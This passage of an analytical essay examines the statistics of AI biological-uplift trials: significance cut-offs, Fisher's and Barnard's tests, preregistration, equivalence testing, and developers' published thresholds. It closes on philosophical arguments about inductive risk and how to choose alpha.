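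In its 2024 study, OpenAI counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10 to check whether the gain in average accuracy mattered in practice. None of the differences in these counts between the arms was statistically significant.

There is a good argument for such a cut-off. According to OpenAI, only a score of 10 means that a person has described the whole step correctly, though scores close to 10 are also worrying. Someone whose score rises from 2 to 4 still has a plan that fails. Suppose one model raises everyone's score from 3 to 4, while another raises one person in five from 3 to 8 and does nothing for the rest. Both add one point to the average, so comparing averages would not distinguish them, even though the second model is much more dangerous.

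Marcus called the cut-off arbitrary and objected that cut-offs discard information. He also doubted that 8 out of 10 corresponds to anything outside the study. Each participant worked alone for a few hours, whereas a real group could take longer, share the work and learn from its mistakes, so an answer that scored 6 might be enough for it to succeed. OpenAI largely concedes the point, writing that nobody yet knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the level probably changes as laboratory technology becomes easier to obtain.

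Walsh asks what is lost when graders turn a written plan into a number. In the RAND trial, the graders considered none of the teams' plans likely to succeed, with or without a chatbot, so both arms scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure. But the plans may have failed for different reasons, and Walsh thinks comparing those reasons could show where to put safeguards. That is a good use of the answers, but developers would still need the statistical test to find out whether the model made failure less common.

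OpenAI tried cut-offs of 7, 8, 9 and 10. So few people scored 9 or 10, except on the ideation task, that those analyses were useless, and a cut-off of 7 gave similar results to 8. OpenAI also counted each person's high scores across the five tasks. For experts, the effect on this count was moderately large but not significant. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the effect on total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only test. The information lost by applying a cut-off probably explains part of this difference, although OpenAI may not have used the same alpha for both.

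The simplest way to keep the advantages of both measures is to test the average and report the number of high scorers next to it. If the researchers think only near-complete answers are dangerous, they can make the count their primary endpoint, but they then need the larger sample size shown in the table.

### Four experts against one

On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus was shocked that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned this comparison, and he wrote that experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model. "Succeed" is a strong word for a score of 8, but the ratio is correct.

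The usual test for such small numbers is Fisher's exact test, which uses the same kind of counting as the Los Alamos example. Five of the 50 experts reached the cut-off. If GPT-4 made no difference, any five of the 50 were equally likely to be the ones, and there are 2,118,760 ways to choose them. In 369,380 of these, at least four of the five are in the AI arm. The one-sided p-value is therefore

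369,380/2,118,760 = 0.17.

Even if the model gave no help, a gap this large would appear about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33, so the model could plausibly halve the number of high scorers or multiply it by 30. Marcus picked this task out of five after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence further.

The trial had little chance of confirming a fourfold increase even if it was real. If GPT-4 raises the share of high scorers from 4% to 16%, Fisher's test with 25 people per arm would detect the increase only about 22% of the time. Marcus was wrong to treat the ratio as a finding, though he was right that the result deserved a follow-up with more experts.

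### Fisher's exact test and Barnard's

The power is low partly because Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that its real false-alarm rate is below the alpha that researchers set. The test takes the total number of successes as given. With five successes in all, the AI arm can have only zero to five of them, so only six p-values are possible. A 5–0 split gives 0.025 and a 4–1 split gives 0.17, so a researcher who sets alpha at 0.05 is really testing at 0.025. With four successes in all, even a 4–0 split gives 0.055, so no result can be significant.

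The effect is large when success is rare. If one person in ten reaches the cut-off in both arms, Fisher's test at 0.05 produces a false alarm in only about 1.4% of trials with 25 people per arm. That is about 3.6 percentage points below the permitted rate, and this extra strictness makes the test more likely to miss real uplift.

OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, published in 1947, for its counts of high scorers. The test treats the number of people in each arm as fixed, since the researchers set it, but lets the total number of successes vary. For every success rate that both arms might share, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the highest of these probabilities, which keeps the false-alarm rate from exceeding alpha whatever the true shared rate is. Because the total can vary, many more results are possible and the p-values are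 more finely spaced, so the false-alarm rate can come closer to alpha. The table compares one-sided p-values for 25 people per arm, using the common version of Barnard's test that ranks results by their standardized difference.

| High scorers, AI arm against control arm | Fisher's test | Barnard's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 0 | 0.117 | 0.044 |
| 4 against 1 | 0.174 | 0.117 |
| 5 against 1 | 0.095 | 0.056 |
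| 6 against 1 | 0.049 | 0.026 |

When one participant in ten is a high scorer, Barnard's test gives a false alarm in about 4.3% of trials, which is still within the limit. Its power to detect an increase from 4% to 16% is about 38%, compared with 22% for Fisher's test. Barnard's test, which OpenAI chose, was therefore better for a trial meant to detect danger. But the comparison of 4 against 1 is not statistically significant on either test.

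### Changes of plan and preregistration

Hong and colleagues first registered a two-proportion z-test, which relies on the normal approximation. That approximation is unreliable when there are few successes, and few participants were completing the core sequence. The researchers switched to Fisher's exact test in their later analysis plan, before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which arm.

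The change made no difference to the main result, where the z-test would have given a p-value of 0.64 instead of 0.76. It did matter for cell culture, where 95 of the 153 people succeeded, enough for the z-test to have worked well. The next table shows several defensible analyses of the cell culture task. The z-test figures are recalculated from the published success rates.

| People analysed | Test | p-value |
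|---|---|---|
| All 153 | Fisher's, one-sided (the final plan) | 0.059 |
| All 153 | z-test, one-sided (the original choice) | 0.042 |
| All 153 | z-test, two-sided | 0.084 |
| The 128 who attended nearly all sessions | Fisher's, one-sided | 0.025 |

Of the four p-values, only the second and fourth fall below 0.05, and none falls below 0.005. A company that wanted to call its model harmless could report the first or third, while a critic who wanted to raise the alarm could report either of the others. The evidence for uplift in cell culture is moderate in every row, even though only two of the results would be called significant at 0.05.

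The researchers also departed from their plan by lowering the pass mark for virus production after the trial but before unblinding. They set it to match what their own staff could achieve. The change affected the primary outcome because virus production is part of the core sequence. A lower pass mark can increase the number of successes and therefore the power, but it could also have favoured one arm.

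Blinding is the main protection against that. Researchers who know only the overall results can see that a pass mark is too high, but not which arm would gain from a lower one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an independent statistician assigned the participants using a public source of random numbers, so that outsiders could check the procedure. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples but took no part in the assessment or analysis, and the staff tested samples from both arms in mixed batches. With these precautions, the researchers could hardly have chosen the test or the pass mark to suit a result.

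A change made after unblinding would deserve much less trust, even with an equally good reason. Under the guidelines, researchers should not change a measure during a study, but if they have to, they should report the results under both the old and new versions. They should also give the reasons for every departure from the plan. According to the guidelines, preregistration adds credibility only if researchers keep to it.

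Preregistration stops a researcher who hopes to find uplift from trying tests and cut-offs until one gives a significant result. It also stops a developer who hopes to find none from finding reasons to prefer a stricter alpha, a two-sided test or a pass mark that nobody reaches. To do this, the registration has to be specific. It leaves little open if it names the score, any cut-off, the test, its direction and alpha, and the people to be analysed. A plan that says only that the trial will "compare accuracy between the arms" leaves open every choice discussed in this section.

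Preregistration does not guarantee good choices. Hong and colleagues registered a primary outcome that almost nobody achieved, and a developer could register an alpha of 0.001 for a trial of 20 people. But critics can object to a registered plan before the results are known, when neither they nor the developer can tell which choice would favour their side.

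## What a non-significant result can rule out

Preregistration specifies how researchers will test for uplift, but not what they can conclude from a non-significant result. Developers often want to conclude that their model is safe to release. Whether a trial supports that conclusion depends on the largest uplift compatible with the data, which readers can get from a confidence interval but not from a p-value alone.

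### What the interval leaves open

In the main result of Hong and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control arm's true rate was the observed 6.6%, this non-significant result is compatible with a true rate in the AI arm of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

The interval excludes very large effects, but which ones depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. That is a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule it out. It is also a gain of 21.6 percentage points, which the trial clearly ruled out, because the interval for the difference between the arms runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The two results differ because success was so rare in the trial that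 even doubling it would have added only a few points.

AI use in the control arm is unlikely to have hidden a large uplift. In exit surveys, only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI tools for the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding those 4 from the analysis changed none of the conclusions.

In one place, Hong and colleagues treat a non-significant result as a sign of no effect. They write that participants who used the models more did not perform better, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But in the cell culture task, the estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Heavier users had higher estimated odds of success, and the data are compatible with a strong link.

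Hong and colleagues handled another comparison better, by testing directly whether the two arms differed. Nonverbal reasoning ability significantly predicted success at cell culture in the control arm (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost the same, but a reader who looked only at the p-values might think that reasoning ability matters less once people have AI. The direct test found no sign of a difference between the arms (p = 0.90).

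### Cell culture

For cell culture, where the result was most favourable to AI (p = 0.059), the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.97 to 1.60 for the ratio of the two success rates. The data are therefore compatible both with no effect and with an increase of more than half in the success rate. It would be odd to call this a finding of no uplift just because the lower end is slightly below 1.

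The interval rules out a doubling of the success rate, but a doubling was already impossible. With 55% of controls succeeding, the ratio would be only about 1.8 even if everyone in the AI arm succeeded. An upper limit on the ratio means little if the control arm's success rate is too high for the ratio to reach that limit.

The lower p-value among people who attended nearly all the sessions (0.025) needs more caution. Leaving out people who attended less carries the same risk as leaving out non-users, because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which arm they were in. This analysis left out 12 people from the control arm and 13 from the AI arm. These similar counts are no sign of a problem, but the kinds of people left out could still differ between the arms. The full comparison is therefore the safer guide to whether AI helped.

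### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues also used their partially pooled Bayesian model, which combines the evidence from all five tasks, to estimate the effect on a hypothetical similar task. The model predicts that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result only by coincidence.

A credible interval can be read more directly than a confidence interval. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Hong and colleagues give an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI more than doubles success on such a task is about 13%. This figure is too high to dismiss, and a developer may find it more useful than the p-value of 0.759 for the core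 sequence.

The extra precision depends on assuming that the tasks are similar, and the model has only five tasks from which to estimate how much the effect of AI varies between them. If the effect varies more than the model estimates, the interval for a new task should be wider.

The tasks also depended on one another, because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding with cell culture, and they chose how to divide their time. If AI helped people finish cell culture sooner, it also gave them more time for virus production. The model accounts for differences in individual skill but not for this effect of one task on the next. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on each task from the effects of task order and timing.

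They conclude that the interval excludes effects above 2.6 times and suggest that limit as a baseline for policy discussions. The limit applies to an average task, but a real attempt involves many tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the chance of passing all three by 1.42³ ≈ 2.9. The trial's core sequence shows no sign of such compounding, but it would be hard to detect with only nine completions.

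### Progress short of completion

Hong and colleagues estimate probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further through each of the four main tasks. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When the starting assumptions are vague, the probability that an effect is positive is roughly one minus the one-sided p-value, so the four results are about as strong as one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04. By the same conversion, the non-significant cell culture result corresponds to a probability of about 94% that AI helped.

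The statistical model behind these estimates assumes that AI changes the odds of completing each step of a task by the same factor. This looks doubtful for cloning, where the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last. AI seems to have helped people get started but not finish. A single odds ratio averages across the steps, even though the last one matters most for judging danger.

Milestones provide a partial check, since the researchers had registered them in advance as an intermediate result for each task. The AI arm did better on every milestone except the one for virus production, where it did slightly worse, although it did better on completing that task. Differences this small and inconsistent could reflect a modest benefit, but chance could also explain much of them.

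### How much weight a later analysis can bear

Hong and colleagues took some precautions against choosing a later analysis for its result. They labelled the pooled analysis as post hoc and published the code. They fitted four versions of the model and chose between them by how well each predicted results not used to fit it, not by the effect of AI it estimated. All four gave similar pooled estimates, though their estimates for individual tasks differed.

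Readers can't tell from this whether the researchers would have pooled the tasks if the main result had been a clear success for AI. The pooled estimate is still the best available summary of the whole trial, and its ratio of about 1.4 is a better starting point for planning the next trial than the 2.15 in the original plan. But it isn't a confirmatory test of uplift or safety, which would require researchers to register the same statistical model before a new trial.

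### Making dangerous uplift the null hypothesis

With an ordinary test, a trial that is too small will usually find no significant uplift, which is the result a developer hopes for. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that uplift is at least as large as the smallest uplift of concern, meaning the smallest improvement that would justify handling the model differently. The developer can rule out uplift that large only if the data are strong enough to reject this hypothesis.

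Suppose the smallest uplift of concern in the invented trial of 100 students is 10 marks. The standard error is 4 marks, so to rule out an uplift that large at an alpha of 0.05, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 marks below the limit, or below 3.4 marks. The students with AI were ahead by 6 marks. The trial is therefore inconclusive, because the ordinary test did not find a significant uplift and the equivalence test does not rule out a dangerous one.

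Researchers can run both tests at once with a 90% confidence interval, because each end of the interval corresponds to a one-sided test at 0.05. The next table shows the possible conclusions when the limit is 10 marks.

| Observed difference | People per arm | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | 50 | −5 to 9 | No uplift shown, dangerous uplift ruled out |
| 6 marks | 50 | −1 to 13 | Neither shown nor ruled out |
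| 12 marks | 50 | 5 to 19 | Uplift shown, may or may not be dangerous |
| 18 marks | 50 | 11 to 25 | Dangerous uplift shown |
| 5 marks | 400 | 3 to 7 | Uplift shown, dangerous uplift ruled out |

The first two rows would both be non-significant under an ordinary test, although only one is reassuring. The last row would be significant, although the uplift is below the limit.

An equivalence test also swaps the two errors. Alpha becomes the probability of clearing a model whose uplift is exactly at the limit, and that probability is lower if the uplift is larger. A small trial will often fail to clear a harmless model, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people and reduce noise in the scores. Under an ordinary test, a careless trial is more likely to give the developer a convenient result.

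### How many people it takes

For pass-or-fail outcomes, suppose both arms have the same true success rate p and the researchers want to rule out a gain of Δ. The number of people they need per arm is

n = (cut-off + margin)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ².

With a success rate of 6.6%, as in Hong and colleagues' control arm, a doubling would be a gain of 6.6 percentage points. For an alpha of 0.05 and a 90% chance of ruling it out, the formula gives

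n = 2.93² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934/0.066² ≈ 240 people per arm.

That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial of their size would have had only about a 50% chance of ruling out such a gain, even if the models were useless.

The calculation treats 6.6% as a known rate. If the limit is instead double the true control rate, the trial also has to estimate that rate and needs over 500 people per arm. A small but real uplift also increases the number of people needed, because the true effect is closer to the limit. If the model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 8.6%, ruling out a gain of 6.6 points takes about 570 people per arm.

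The next table applies equivalence tests to the actual result of 4 completions in 77 against 5 in 76. The p-values are approximate because there were so few completions.

| Uplift to be ruled out | p-value | Ruled out at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles | 0.07 | No |
| Success rate rises by 6.6 points | 0.03 | Yes |
| Success rate triples | 0.01 | Yes |
| Success rate rises by 21.6 points, as planned | Below 0.001 | Yes |

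The first two rows give different answers, even though an increase of 6.6 points would exactly double the observed control rate, because the true control rate may be lower. If it is 4%, for example, a doubling adds only 4 points, which the trial cannot exclude. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance both the size of the limit and whether to express it in percentage points or as a ratio. The trial was still more informative than "not significant" suggests, because it provides good evidence against a tripling, though not quite enough against a doubling.

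### Who has proposed a limit

An equivalence test requires a smallest uplift of concern, and few organisations have named one. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Gupta and colleagues defined a material uplift as a gain of at least 10%, but they did not use that threshold to show that a smaller gain was safe.

Anthropic has published the clearest limits for judging uplift. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic judged, based on its threat analysis, that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk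 acceptable, while 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

The average score was 25% in the control group, 63% in the group with Claude Opus 4, and 42% in the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. Anthropic reported uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not require the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, but that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for them.

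The upper limit of 5 times could not have been reached in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect average with Claude would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the average scores, it could not have been reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. In that case, only the lower limit could have affected the decision.

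### The estimate or its upper bound?

Anthropic compared the 2.8 limit with the estimated uplift. An equivalence test would compare the limit with the upper confidence bound on the uplift, which depends on the trial's precision. The system card gives the scores as 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% for Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4, but its account of the trial doesn't define the ±. The next table shows approximate one-sided 95% upper bounds under three common meanings of the ±, assuming nine people per group.

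| If ± means | Upper bound, Opus 4 | Upper bound, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 4.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Standard error of the average | 6.3 times | 4.4 times |

For Opus 4, the upper bound is above 2.8 whichever meaning is used, so Anthropic was right not to rule out the higher risk level, even though the estimate was below the limit. Anthropic allowed informally for uncertainty and applied the stricter protections as a precaution. It later said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

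For Sonnet 4, whether the trial is evidence of safety depends on what the ± means, which is not defined. The trial supports that conclusion comfortably if the ± is a standard deviation, barely if it is half of a 95% interval, and not at all if it is a standard error. Anthropic also had other evidence, including red-teaming by experts, so its decision did not depend on this trial alone.

Anthropic used a different task for Claude Opus 4.5. Experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures, errors serious enough to ruin the procedure. Anthropic preregistered two signals of increasing capability: an uplift of more than 2 times in the average score, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 with the model. Neither signal appeared, as the experts with Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 0.668, an uplift of 1.97 times, and made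 an average of 5.8 critical failures.

No trial of realistic size that measures an uplift of 1.97 can rule out a true uplift of 2. This trial had 10 people with the model and 11 controls, according to the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The controls must have averaged about 34 points out of 100, so the ratio would have reached 2 if one of them had scored 5 or 6 points lower. Nearly half of the uplifts that fit the result well are above the limit of 2. Anthropic had committed to this tripwire in advance, and it gave a definite answer, but the opposite answer was almost as likely.

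Reporting the scores to three decimal places overstated their certainty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the Opus 4.5 results as a score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures. The revised score is further from the limit, but the revision is about six times as large as the original gap between the score and the limit.

### When a small trial is enough

By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had replaced the limit of 4.5 critical failures with a stricter one of 1.8. The next table summarises the virology trials.

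| Model | People with the model | Controls | Time allowed | Average critical failures | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 days | 5.8, later 5.6 | Fewer than 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 3 days | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 3 days | 4.3 | Fewer than 1.8 |

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the controls, but their results still fell short of Anthropic's standard for a notable capability, an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol. A small trial can convincingly rule out an effect when the result is far from the threshold, and twelve people were enough here. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four, so it is very unlikely that chance hid a true average below 1.8.

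The choice of limit mattered more here than the sample size. With 4.3 critical failures, Mythos Preview would have triggered the signal that Anthropic registered for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had warned that it might update its limits, and it changed this one before reporting on Mythos Preview, so there is no sign that it did so to accommodate the result. A limit of 1.8 is also defensible, because one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure. Still, changing the limit from one year to the next can change whether a model counts as notable, and readers need the reasons for the change to decide which verdict to trust.

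In another trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, but the graders found none. If 26% of such biologists could produce a plan like that, a group of ten would still produce none about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The trial therefore rules out only success rates above roughly a quarter, which is a weak limit because even a 1% rate would be alarming. Anthropic describes no control group, so the assessment of uplift rested on the graders' judgement.

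Conclusions are harder to draw about later models. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping well-resourced teams to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the model's successor, finds that most of the case depends on failures the successor showed when people tested it, for instance in strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such failures are useful evidence, but without an estimate of how often the same testers would notice a dangerous ability, nobody can calculate the chance that they missed one.

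### Claims of safety without a trial

Developers leave the same gap in their reasoning when they rely on benchmarks. In 2024, OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model could help experts plan a biological attack but could not meaningfully help novices create a weapon, because novices would still lack laboratory skills. A finding that it could help novices would have required extra safeguards before release. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study to test directly whether the model helped novices, but it released the model first and cited three multiple-choice tests.

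Luca Righetti, who later worked on Hong and colleagues' trial, argued that these tests did not establish the conclusion. A poor score is evidence of safety only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. He went through the three tests with this standard:

- On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the final model scored 81%, about the same as experts with internet access (79%). It did not fail.
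- On a test of unwritten practical knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%. OpenAI published no expert score, so nobody could tell whether this was a failure.
- On a test of planning DNA cloning, a near-final version scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. This was a real gap, but the experts had specialised software that the model lacked, and the questions may be harder than anything a novice would need.

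The cloning test had only 41 questions, so a 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 24% to 54%. That whole range is below the expert average, which supports a gap between the model and experts under the test's conditions, but it doesn't show how well a novice would do with the model. Righetti suggested that working through a problem in stages might raise the score, and pointed out that novices in an earlier OpenAI test did much better with GPT-4o than GPT-4o apparently did alone. But o1-preview's cloning score did not clearly improve when the US AI Safety Institute gave it access to DNA software.

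Righetti thought the published results left open whether o1-preview was dangerous, and he credited OpenAI with releasing enough detail for outsiders to see this. His standard works like an equivalence test because the developer has to show that the ability is absent, not just that its presence is unproven.

### Reporting what a trial could have shown

Righetti also helped write the STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under its checklist, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and give measures of uncertainty. They should also say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, disclose whether they registered those conditions in advance, and report any notable disagreements over what the results mean.

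The first version of the checklist covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people, but these requests suit uplift trials well. McCaslin and colleagues say Anthropic's Opus 4 trial may have limited value if outsiders cannot examine its methods. Anthropic met the first request by publishing its limits of 2.8 and 5 times. It did not fully meet the request for uncertainty, because it left its ± undefined and gave only a range of group sizes.

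A developer should also report an uplift trial's power to rule out the smallest uplift of concern, which takes one or two sentences. For example, if the ± in the Opus 4 trial is a standard deviation, Anthropic could have written that, with about nine people per group, the trial could rule out an uplift of 2.8 times only if the measured uplift was below about 2.

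## Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

A statistician can calculate how much a trial's miss rate rises when its false-alarm rate falls, but not which error is worse. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should make that judgement themselves. The dispute matters for uplift trials because choosing an alpha involves making that judgement, even if the person choosing doesn't realise it.

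### Rudner's argument

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm that may follow from each error. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements in their scientific work, and not only when they choose what to study. His premise was that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Since no evidence completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

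We would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

In a statistical test, choosing the significance level involves the judgement. Someone who uses 0.05 out of habit still makes it, but without examining it. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by stating such judgements openly, and that ignoring them leaves part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control".

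The hypothesis that a model gives no dangerous uplift is much more like Rudner's hypothesis about the drug than his hypothesis about the belt buckles. Rudner wanted the strongest evidence for this kind of hypothesis, but a developer that reads a non-significant result as a sign of safety is accepting it on weak evidence.

### Leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that nobody can accept or reject a hypothesis without weighing the consequences. He concluded that scientists should do neither, and should instead report the hypothesis's probability and let the people who use it decide. Suppose that tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability could be high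 enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject the batch would be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's standard to both would deny the vet a usable vaccine.

An uplift trial can also inform several decisions, such as whether a company releases a model publicly or only to vetted biologists, and whether a government passes a law that covers every developer. In the invented trial with 50 students per arm, the AI arm scored 6 marks higher. That result is about 1.9 times as probable if the model gives 10 marks of uplift as if it gives none. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of uplift is now 1.9/2.9, or about 65%. A company can act on this probability without knowing whether the result was significant. If it thinks a false alarm is as bad as a miss, it needs a probability above 50%, so it should add safeguards.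 If it thinks a false alarm is four times as bad, it needs at least 80%, so it should not.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a hypothesis's probability means accepting another hypothesis, that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and he allowed that those difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his view didn't resemble science as we know it, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, without a degree of confirmation.

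Rudner's objection matters in practice for an uplift trial. The 65% depends on even odds beforehand. If the researchers had started with a 10% probability of uplift, the result would have been 17%. They could leave out the starting odds and publish only the ratio of 1.9, but someone still had to choose 10 marks as the uplift to compare with zero and decide that the scores were reliable enough to use.

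Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Developers' safety reports, for example, usually state whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, not how probable it is that it has, so whoever turns the evidence into a yes or a no decides how much doubt is tolerable. *Inductive Risk* defends a broader version of Rudner's argument, but notes that even a narrow reading poses a problem for value-free science in policy advice. Uplift trials fall well within the narrow reading, because developers run them to inform a decision.

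### Judgements made before the test

Jeffrey's division of labour only works if scientists can reach a probability without weighing the consequences of error. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they often can't, because they risk error when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. False alarms in these studies lead to excessive regulation, which is costly for industry, and misses lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but one two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly 3 million dollars.

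In a study that Dow Chemical published in 1978, toxicologists examined slides of rat livers for tumours. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the same slides in 1980, and a team hired on behalf of the paper industry did so in 1990. The three evaluations gave different results. The seven pathologists on the last team disagreed about how to classify some growths and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after their evaluation. Pathologists can't tell from the slides alone whether it is better to call every borderline growth harmless and miss some cancers, or to call them all cancers and raise false alarms.

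Blinding solves this problem only if borderline cases are equally common in every group. In the dioxin study they were most common at the two higher doses, where the livers also showed other signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from those rats. Graders in an uplift trial may be in a similar position. OpenAI did not tell its graders who had used GPT-4, but answers written with the model tended to be longer and more detailed, so an experienced grader might have guessed. If borderline answers are more common in the AI arm, a lenient grader will measure more uplift than a strict one, even if both are honest.

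Douglas argues that values may influence only how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a given risk of error. They are not evidence themselves, so a developer's wish for its model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. She also thinks scientists cannot leave every such decision to the public, because many never come to public attention. Secrecy makes this problem worse in biology. OpenAI released its scores but withheld the tasks and grading rubrics, which could have helped an attacker. Outsiders can therefore apply a different alpha to the scores but cannot regrade the answers.

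### Calculating alpha from the costs

Jerzy Neyman, who with Egon Pearson made it possible to calculate miss rates, wrote in 1957 that the level of significance should vary with the circumstances of each problem. Lakens (2019) quotes this advice in a blog post and describes two ways of following it. Researchers can minimize the combined rate of false alarms and misses, or they can balance the two rates. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, show how to include the costs of the errors and the probability that the effect is real. For an uplift trial, the best alpha is the one that minimizes

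(cost of a false alarm × probability of no uplift × alpha) + (cost of a miss × probability of uplift × miss rate).

To calculate the miss rate, the researchers first have to choose the size of uplift they would least like to miss. Suppose they choose half a standard deviation and have 25 people per arm, as in each of OpenAI's two cohorts. A real uplift of that size is δ = 1.77 standard errors above zero. The total cost is lowest at the point where a further small rise in alpha would add as much cost as it saves. Under the normal approximation, that point is at a cut-off of

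δ/2 + ln(K)/δ standard errors,

where K is the cost of a false alarm times the probability of no uplift, divided by the cost of a miss times the probability of uplift.

If the two errors are equally bad and uplift is as likely as not, K is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The best cut-off is then halfway between no uplift and the uplift of concern, at 0.88 standard errors. This gives an alpha of 0.19 and a miss rate of 19%. With the usual alpha of 0.05, the miss rate would be 45%, and the average of the two error rates would rise from 19% to 25%.

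The formula also works in reverse. Given an alpha, we can calculate how harmful someone would have to believe a missed danger is, relative to a false alarm, for that alpha to be the best choice. The next table shows the results for 25 people per arm and even odds.

| Alpha | Miss rate | Best choice if a false alarm is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 19% | As bad as a miss |
| 0.05 | 45% | About 4 times as bad as a miss |
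| 0.005 | 79% | About 20 times as bad |
| 0.001 | 91% | About 50 times as bad |

OpenAI's corrected significance threshold was probably between 0.001 and 0.005. If real uplift is as likely as not, a threshold that strict makes sense for any one of its tests only if a false alarm is 20 to 50 times as bad as a miss. Yet OpenAI wrote in the same report that misses could be much worse than false alarms.

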